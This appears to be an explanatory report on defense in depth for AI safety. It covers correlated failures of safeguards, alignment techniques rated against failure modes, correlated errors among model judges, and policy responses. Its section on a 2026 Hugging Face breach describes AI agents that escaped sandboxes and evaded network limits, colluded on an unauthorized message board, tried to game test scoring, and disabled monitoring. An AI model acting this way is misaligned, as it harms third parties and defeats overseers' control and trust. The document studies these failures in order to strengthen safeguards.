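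The experiment covers a single task, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language. A majority vote is also more fragile than a set of barriers, since two wrong programs out of three can defeat it. A harm must get past every barrier. Still, a third barrier built on the same misunderstanding as the other two wouldn't stop the cases they let through.

### Fukushima

Physical equipment can fail together too. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and its backup diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami came over the seawall and flooded most of the generators or the electrical panels that distributed their power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

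Each reactor had more than one backup generator, which protected well against a mechanical fault in any one of them but poorly against a flood, because so much of the electrical equipment was low down on the same site. One air-cooled generator, located higher up at reactor 6, kept working, and operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe.

A set of layers can therefore have a different β for different causes of failure. The generators' β may have been small for mechanical faults, but it was close to one for a large tsunami. Similarly, two AI safeguards might fail independently when ordinary users make odd requests but fail together when a model is trying to deceive its developers. A low correlation in everyday use would then be weak evidence that the safeguards would fail independently against a deceptive model.

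### When redundancy adds risk

In the beta-factor model, an extra layer may not help, but it never increases the risk. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra layers can increase the risk in real organizations. His 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He warned that efforts to improve security could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

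Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists three mechanisms from Sagan's article: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. A new guard can introduce a common-mode error by being an insider threat. Suppose each guard has a 1 percent chance of being willing to help attackers, and one such guard is enough to defeat the system. With ten guards, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 percent. Social shirking happens when each guard takes less care because someone else is also watching. Overcompensation happens when people feel safer and so take greater risks.

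Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of the mechanisms, including common-mode error. They show that more guards can make a system less secure under plausible rules, but they can't show how often this happens at real facilities.

Overcompensation can happen in software too. According to Knight and Leveson, advocates of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting would make up the difference. Someone proposed buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. This might have been a reasonable way to save money if the versions had failed independently. With shared mistakes, it would have made every version worse in return for less protection than the advocates expected.

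An AI developer could make the same trade by releasing a riskier model because a monitoring system is watching it, or by cutting back on safety training because a filter will catch the worst outputs. Safeguards also need access of their own, and a monitor that can read every message and interrupt a system is a valuable target for an attacker. OscarD (2025) adds in the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that extra components interact and make it harder to think clearly about the whole defense. So an extra layer is worth adding only if it prevents more harm than it causes, including any harm from people taking less care because of it.

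### Attackers who look for gaps

An average failure rate is a reasonable guide to a hazard that occurs at random, such as a pump breaking, but an intelligent attacker looks for the cases that every layer handles badly.

In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the two systems failed together on 1.64 percent of tasks overall. An attacker who submitted only hard tasks would succeed 3.24 percent of the time, although the systems themselves would be no worse. If the layers shared a complete blind spot, the attacker could succeed every time, even if ordinary users rarely came across it. An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If three independent layers fail together 0.1 percent of the time, an attacker with 2,000 independent attempts would have about an 86 percent chance of getting through at least once.

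OscarD concludes that one very secure layer can be better than many weak ones. His example is a government with secret knowledge of software flaws, which could get through any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs. A commenter on the post objects that in safety engineering, a second barrier supplements a strong first one instead of replacing it. That describes good practice, but a developer with a fixed number of engineers still has to decide whether to improve an old safeguard or build a new one.

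Weak layers can still slow an attacker down, use up the attacker's resources and alert the defenders. *The solution to alignment is many not one* also argues that a misaligned AI wouldn't know exactly which defenses its developers had in place, so it would struggle to plan a way around all of them. This advantage may not last, since AI companies publish much of their safety research and models learn from published text.

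As Dung and Mai note, researchers have shown in tests that several standard safety techniques used together can fail to remove a dangerous behavior.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai set out to find which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They believe that nobody had given the question dedicated treatment before. They chose seven techniques:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people judge a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely.
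- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** another AI model does some or all of the judging, following principles that people have written.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.
- **AI debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
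- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and change the model's behavior by altering them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals in the world.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers use the results to train a stronger system. They then repeat the process.

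They compared these with seven failure modes. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

1. Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
2. Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
3. Deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
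4. Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
5. Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behavior in unrelated areas.
6. Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. Generalization: a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

The ratings below come from the version published in July 2026. "Fails" means Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique, and "holds" means they think it would not.

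| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| RLAIF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
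| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are easy to adopt because they fit the way developers already train models. But they share five of the seven failure modes, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same ratings on all seven. Stacking them might therefore achieve little against a deceptive model. All three reward a model for behavior that a supervisor approves of, so a model that had learned to pretend could satisfy a human judge, an AI judge and a weaker supervisor in the same way. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on techniques like these carries high risk.

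Some of the ratings are doubtful because the paper's table and text disagree about two techniques, in both the October 2025 preprint and the published version. The table marks Scientist AI as unclear on capability, but the text calls capability a failure mode, partly because a sufficiently capable system might develop goals anyway. The table also lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but the text suggests that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both, which would give the technique four failure modes instead of two. Neither disagreement affects the ratings of the three techniques that place little extra burden on developers.

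Dung and Mai see promise in combining AI debate with representation engineering. By their ratings, debate fails under five conditions. Representation engineering fails under only one of those five, dangerous generalization, but it also fails under deception, where debate does not. The two techniques therefore share at least one failure condition, although the paper's discussion, unlike its table and earlier text, describes deception as the only condition under which representation engineering fails. Dung and Mai also know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system, so half of the pair is unproven.

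Some techniques may be incompatible. Developers usually give a model most of its abilities first and then train it to behave well. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering fit this sequence. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and good behavior in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new kind of system. A developer that wants a layer whose failures are less correlated with those of its other layers may therefore have to change how it builds the model, and competition makes companies reluctant to do that. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try Scientist AI or iterated amplification.

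Dung and Mai based these ratings on judgement, not measurement, and call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain." Two techniques that share a failure mode don't necessarily fail on the same occasions, since each might catch some deceptive models that the other misses. The paper gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate β from it. The choice of failure modes also increases the overlap, because Dung and Mai deliberately looked for general conditions that might affect many techniques. A list that included every weakness peculiar to one technique would show less overlap.

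The comparison also leaves out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls. Dung and Mai describe these as promising parts of a wider defense because they differ so much from training methods. For instance, a sandbox that blocks network access can work even if the model inside it is dishonest. It has weaknesses, such as software bugs, but RLHF is less likely to share them.

From this arithmetic, they conclude that researchers should favor techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of existing ones, often even over techniques that fail less. Suppose a developer's current technique fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second that fails only 5 percent of the time, but always on cases the first also misses, leaves a 5 percent risk. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a 3 percent risk.

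### Correlated errors between language models

Some of the correlation can be measured. It matters because many AI safeguards are themselves AI models that rate answers, filter requests or monitor other models for signs of trouble, and a model is a poor check on another that makes the same mistakes.

Raw agreement is a misleading measure here because two models that are each right 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 90 percent of questions, even if they never make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced a measure of agreement on mistakes that corrects for chance. According to Ghanem's summary, they found that models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models become more capable, and they argue that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models. If the trend continues, a stack of AI monitors could gain less from each added monitor even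 as every monitor improves.

Other studies that Ghanem reviews are consistent with this. One analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models found that at least 62 percent contained vulnerabilities and that the models made broadly the same coding errors. Panickssery and colleagues found that models used as judges recognize and favor their own writing. A developer that uses one model to both produce and review work should therefore expect the review to be lenient.

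Hiring a different company to audit an AI system is only part of making the audit independent. IEEE 1012, a widely used engineering standard, defines independent verification by technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem points out that two organizations could meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Even rival vendors train their models on much of the same public text, so an attacker who planted harmful examples in that text might affect both the system and its checker.

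Safeguards of a different kind are more promising. Conventional software that follows fixed rules, or a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, won't inherit a language model's blind spots, though each covers only some faults. Human reviewers can also help, but they lose some independence if they read the AI's verdict before forming their own, and they may share biases with one another.

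Ghanem proposes a test of whether a checker is independent of the system it checks. Researchers would measure how often the checker misses that system's own mistakes, then divide that rate by how often it misses mistakes from an unrelated source. Miss rates of 30 and 20 percent, for example, would give a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of one indicates independence, and anything higher means the two tend to fail together. So far, the measurements cover pairs of programs and models that judge other models. Ghanem hypothesizes that failures coincide when related models build, defend and test the same software, but nobody has measured this directly.

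## Can layers reinforce each other without failing together?

Defense in depth works best when layers fail separately. Suleyman's tenth step, coherence, is to make the measures strengthen one another, but measures that do this usually depend on one another too. If a government grants licenses based on audits, good audits make the licenses more meaningful, but the licenses are worthless if the audits are bad.

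A small calculation shows how far the two aims conflict. Suppose a country uses audits and licenses to keep dangerous AI systems off the market, and either can stop a given system. Each fails 10 percent of the time if the government has competent inspectors and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't. Apart from this shared need for inspectors, their failures are independent. With no competent inspectors, both measures fail in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, of cases. With an 80 percent chance of having competent inspectors, both fail in

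0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.08

or 8 percent of cases. So the inspectors are well worth hiring, even though both measures then rely on the same people.

However, each measure now fails 20 percent of the time overall, so if the failures were independent, both would fail only 4 percent of the time. The government could reach that figure by giving auditors and licensing officers separate staffs, as long as they didn't share a budget or a minister. Shared support is much better than none, but in this example it leaves twice the risk of separate support. Coherence therefore conflicts with independence mainly where several measures rely on one support that has no substitute.

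Suleyman doesn't draw this distinction. In his 2024 essay, he wants citizens to demand responsible technology, much as demand for green energy has pushed companies and governments to act. Public pressure would then support nearly everything else on the list. If the public lost interest, company boards, legislators and diplomats would all feel less pressure at once.

### What each measure needs

Auditors who rely on a developer's permission get only the access the developer offers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.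 *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, although the activity behind the breach had begun in May.

METR thanked OpenAI for the access and called it an excellent precedent, but it wants future investigators to have more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists its requests, which include letting investigators run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and suggested that legislators consider compelling access after severe incidents, comparing this to the powers of the NTSB,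 the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Legal powers don't guarantee good answers either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and later complained of receiving "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

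Licensing needs reliable tests, because a regulator can't refuse a dangerous system without recognizing it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes her as saying that it's also "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." If-then commitments and many audits use the same kinds of capability tests as licensing, so a model that hid its abilities during testing could get past all three.

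Choke points need enforcement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, helped provide restricted chips to China. Megaspeed is a major customer of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Because choke points involve so few suppliers, one large leak can undo much of their effect.

Public pressure depends on companies disclosing incidents. OpenAI and other companies have often revealed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California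 Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out, and no court has tested the allegation. If it's true, the public had no chance to react to about two-thirds of the incidents.

Treaties need verification, and AI makes this difficult even when nobody is cheating. A government whose systems are attacked has to know whether another government ordered the attack, a criminal group launched it, or an AI agent acted without instructions. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how the United States or China could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents wasn't deliberate.

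### Ten steps that must all succeed

Many of the ten steps therefore work only if others work too. Suppose containment required all ten of Suleyman's steps to succeed, and each had an 80 percent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all ten would succeed would be 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. For the whole plan to have an 80 percent chance, each step would need a chance of about 98 percent.

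Correlation helps a plan in which every step has to work, although it hurts a set of barriers. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the political climate is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable. Each step is 95 percent likely to succeed in a favorable climate and 65 percent likely in an unfavorable one. Each step still succeeds 80 percent of the time on average, but all ten now succeed about 31 percent of the time. This is a good argument for coherence in a political program, but the same advice can be wrong for a set of safeguards.

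Backups help more. If each of the ten steps could succeed in either of two independent ways, and each way was 80 percent likely to work, each step would succeed 96 percent of the time and all ten would succeed about 66 percent of the time. For audits, one way might be a contract that gives investigators access to a developer's records, and the other a law that compels access if the developer refuses. Such a plan is coherent because its parts support one another, but no part relies on only one other part.

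The 11 percent figure isn't an estimate of the program's real chances, because nobody knows the probabilities, most of the steps can partly succeed, and containment may not require all of them. If it required only the four kinds of measures that Suleyman called necessary in 2024, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 41 percent at the same odds for each.

### How one measure can weaken another

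These calculations assume that adding one measure never damages the others, but in politics a weak measure may take the place of a stronger one.

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence." The signatories promise internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). If legislators conclude that the accord has dealt with the problem, it will have taken the place of a law.

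There isn't much evidence that this has happened. The administration opposed strict regulation well before the accord. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." So the realistic alternative to the accord may have been no new federal measure. The accord also did not rule out later regulation.

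Competition can weaken several measures at once. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause development with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses now depends on its rivals' progress as well as on its own safeguards and its willingness to keep its word.

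If every frontier developer adopted that rule, none would have to pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. A close race would therefore remove the pause requirement from all the companies' policies at once, even though the policies might look like separate protections. In the beta-factor model, β would then be close to one, and this is probably when pauses would matter most. A defender of the change could answer that a pause by one company does little good if less careful rivals carry on. That may be true, but then the original pledge already depended on what rivals did, and it needed a law or an agreement among developers to be effective.

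The same competition affects governments. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This gives the state a financial reason to treat AI companies leniently, and investors' enthusiasm puts pressure on the companies too. California still sued OpenAI in November, so the pressure doesn't always decide the outcome.

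A law at one level of government can also block laws at another. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a congressional draft that would do this. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. That version would stop states from imposing new obligations for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

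The dispute over federal and state AI law is a practical example of the tension between coherence and independence. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants a single national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gives the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He expects such inconsistencies to hurt small businesses most. But a mistake in a single national standard would leave the whole country exposed.

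Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, argues that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He objects to the three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI." He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety with the states. This division gives each level a clear job, but it leaves the federal government without state backup on the worst risks.

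On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption," meaning federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. Companies would get less uniformity than Schruers wants, but states could make up for a federal rule that proved too weak. Trahan hasn't released the full text, so the details could still change how much of that backup remains.

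Two of Suleyman's steps, choke points and alliances, can also work against each other. Days before Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the United States stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chip restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a reason to withhold cooperation on safety. The meeting went ahead and both sides promised to work together on AI, so the damage seems limited so far.

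### The breach at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach shows in detail how protections inside a company can fail together. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and, for most tests, apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and entered Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack either target.

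METR and Redwood's investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests.

At least four protections failed. Two seemingly separate ones, the restrictions on internet access and on communication between agents, relied on the same internal software service, so agents that misused it could defeat both. Monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the tests, and the company's internal reporting didn't get an early warning to the people who needed it.

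OpenAI had also switched off certain safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do. This was reasonable, since a test with every safeguard in place can't show how dangerous a model would be without them. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe, so one decision had removed several layers. But testing meant to show OpenAI which protections it needed also exposed another company to harm. Sagan had warned that security measures can backfire in this way.

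According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The people leading the response to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Staff repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had found new ways around the restrictions.

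The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's systems. Investigators connected that activity with the Hugging Face breach on July 20, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21. OpenAI took four days from Hugging Face's announcement, and nine from the start of the attack's peak, to discover that its own agents were responsible.

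Hugging Face caught an intrusion that OpenAI had missed. It was in a good position to do so because it had its own staff and monitoring, whereas a second monitoring team inside OpenAI might have had the same incomplete information as the first. But identifying the culprit took evidence from OpenAI's systems, so explaining what had happened required information from both companies.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and only later as a case of misaligned behavior. The diagnosis affects which layer to fix. Repairing software closes one route, but a model that tends to look for forbidden shortcuts may find another, as the agents did three days after the response began on July 5.

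The technical report includes the lesson that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another" across prevention, detection and mitigation, which is close to the NRC's definition of defense in depth. A later incident suggests that this lesson is hard to apply. On September 20, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, because nothing stopped it automatically and human reviewers had to step in. If so, detection had improved more than mitigation had.

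Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A monitor is not an independent layer against a system that can switch it off, even if it works well otherwise.

OpenAI isn't the only company affected. In July, the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests going back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. Companies that train similar models and test them in similar ways may share weaknesses even if they share no equipment. And if several developers hired the same outside firm to run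 their tests, a mistake in that firm's setup could expose all of them and the public at once.

### What the other layers did next

Between July and December 2026, companies, governments and courts took some action on AI safety. Some of it was a response to the incidents, some had begun earlier, and only part of it has legal force.

| Measure | When it began | Response to the incidents? | Legal force |
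|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training delays and pauses | July 2026 onward | Yes | Voluntary |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | September 2026 | Probably | Voluntary |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Probably | Voluntary |
| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | Unclear | Political agreement |
| California's lawsuit | November 2026 | Yes | Binding if the court grants an order |
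| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Before July 21, 2026 | No | Investigation only |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft by June 2026 | No, though revised since | Binding if enacted |
| Connecticut's AI law, SB 5 | Passed by May 2026 | No | Binding |

The companies acted first. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model most responsible for the breach, delayed some training runs and tightened its controls on internet access. After the September 20 escape, it also paused training of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had already dropped its pledge to pause, so a company may stop without a standing commitment if the failure is visible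 enough, but it also decides when to start again.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, as part of a plan for slowing AI development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Permanent evaluators could learn far more than three investigators in six days. But their access would still depend on the company's consent, so a company under pressure could withdraw it when outside scrutiny was most useful.

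The White House accord was vague at first but has become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. It also reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and that the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are partly meant to prevent models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, which closely matches what happened in the July breach.

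The companies will hire their own auditors, so the auditors will lack the financial independence that the IEEE standard for verification requires. If all six companies hired the same firm, they would also share its blind spots. Trump has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" that is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such senior officials could put a lot of pressure on a company that broke its promises. But the accord is voluntary, so the pressure would last only as long as the administration wanted to apply it.

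State governments could use powers they already had. In August, fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in September and on November 16 became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, both old legal claims that aren't specific to AI. The state wants a court order making OpenAI change its testing, and penalties of $2,500 for every proven violation.

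These general laws have an advantage over rules written for AI because legislators didn't have to predict this kind of accident. They are also independent of the accord and of OpenAI's own policies, although the evidence still comes partly from OpenAI. But the lawsuit came four months after the breach, and a judgment will take longer, so the lawsuit can punish or correct a failure but could not have stopped this one. Connecticut's AI law is more specific, but the state's legislature had already passed it by May, when the trade group Schruers heads asked the governor to veto it.

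Two of the most prominent federal measures were also under way before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in June. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had started before OpenAI's disclosure. Counting either measure as a response would overstate how quickly the other layers reacted.

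Public pressure may have more effect on the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the poll combined AI and data centers, it doesn't show how many voters feared uncontrolled agents and how many were angry about electricity bills. The law firm expects new safety bills, though a Democratic Congress and a Republican president will have to agree on them.

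People who want more oversight don't always want it to be coherent. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders in the House of Representatives have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Several committees with overlapping powers might catch more problems than one panel would, but each might also assume that another was dealing with the matter, which is the social shirking that Sagan described among guards.

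International measures have made the least progress. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, has asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

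The channel could still reduce the damage from an accident, like the emergency response at a nuclear plant. But it depends on other layers for the facts. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, American officials would have had little to tell Beijing until OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

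## How does the ten-step list compare with other multi-level plans?

Since *The Coming Wave* came out in 2023, researchers, AI companies and a US government contractor have written their own plans for controlling advanced AI. Most combine technical work with action by companies and governments, as Suleyman's list does. They differ on where to start, when to tighten rules and what to do if a measure fails.

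*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, comes closest to Suleyman's list in scope. They describe the article, published in *Science*, as a consensus paper. Three months earlier, Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall of the company Gladstone AI had finished *Defense in Depth: An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* (2024) for the US State Department.

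Two plans from 2025 are narrower. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, concentrates on rivalry between states. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers only what a developer can do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.

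The other two plans came out within days of each other in September 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps for slowing AI development. Microsoft AI, Suleyman's division, then published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for how the company's models should behave.

| | Ten steps | 2024 consensus paper | Gladstone plan | Superintelligence Strategy | DeepMind approach | Amodei's steps | Microsoft code |
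|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazards | Misuse, accidents, social disruption | Social harm, misuse, loss of control | Weaponization, loss of control | Rival states, terrorists, loss of control | Misuse, misalignment | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | Misuse, loss of control, emotional dependence |
| Levels | Engineering to the general public | Research, companies, states, international bodies | Research, national law, treaties | National and international | One developer | Companies, democracies, the world | One company's models |
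| Who must act | Everyone | Developers, funders, governments | Mainly the US government | Mainly the US government | Developers | Developers, then governments | Microsoft and its customers |
| Order | Loose, from engineers outward | Company promises until regulation is ready | Set phases | Three parts at once | Two defenses at once | Flexible | Consultation, then use in training from 2027 |
| Trigger for stricter measures | None | Dangerous capabilities | Time needed to match leading models | A rival's bid for dominance | Dangerous capabilities | Speed of AI self-improvement | None |
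| Budget | Share of developers' R&D | Share of AI R&D | No total in the summary | No total | No total | No total | No total |
| Sign of success | People understand and manage failures | Developers show that risk is within limits | Matching a leading model takes long enough | No state bids for dominance | Evidence that a system is safe enough | Outside evaluators confirm safe practice | Results on tests of 15 behaviors |
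| If a layer fails | Other steps may help | Resilience, or a halt | Overlapping controls, contingency plans | Sabotage, up to physical attack | Monitoring and access limits | Evaluators report it | The model abandons the task |

### Two sets of research problems

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues begin with a shortage of safety research, citing estimates that it makes up only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. They divide the missing work into two sets of problems.

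Researchers need breakthroughs on one set of problems to make AI reliably safe. They have to supervise systems that can produce false but convincing answers, make their behavior predictable in unfamiliar situations, and understand what happens inside large models. They also need ways to reduce bias and account for the values of the many populations AI will affect. They have to prepare for failures seen so far only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that takes control of the signals used to reward it during training.

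The other set would help governments manage AI, or limit the damage if safety research and regulation fail. It includes better tests for dangerous capabilities and for a model's tendency to use them. It also includes ways to assess risk across society, because a model's abilities alone don't determine how much harm it will do. The last item is resilience, meaning tools to detect and resist AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns.

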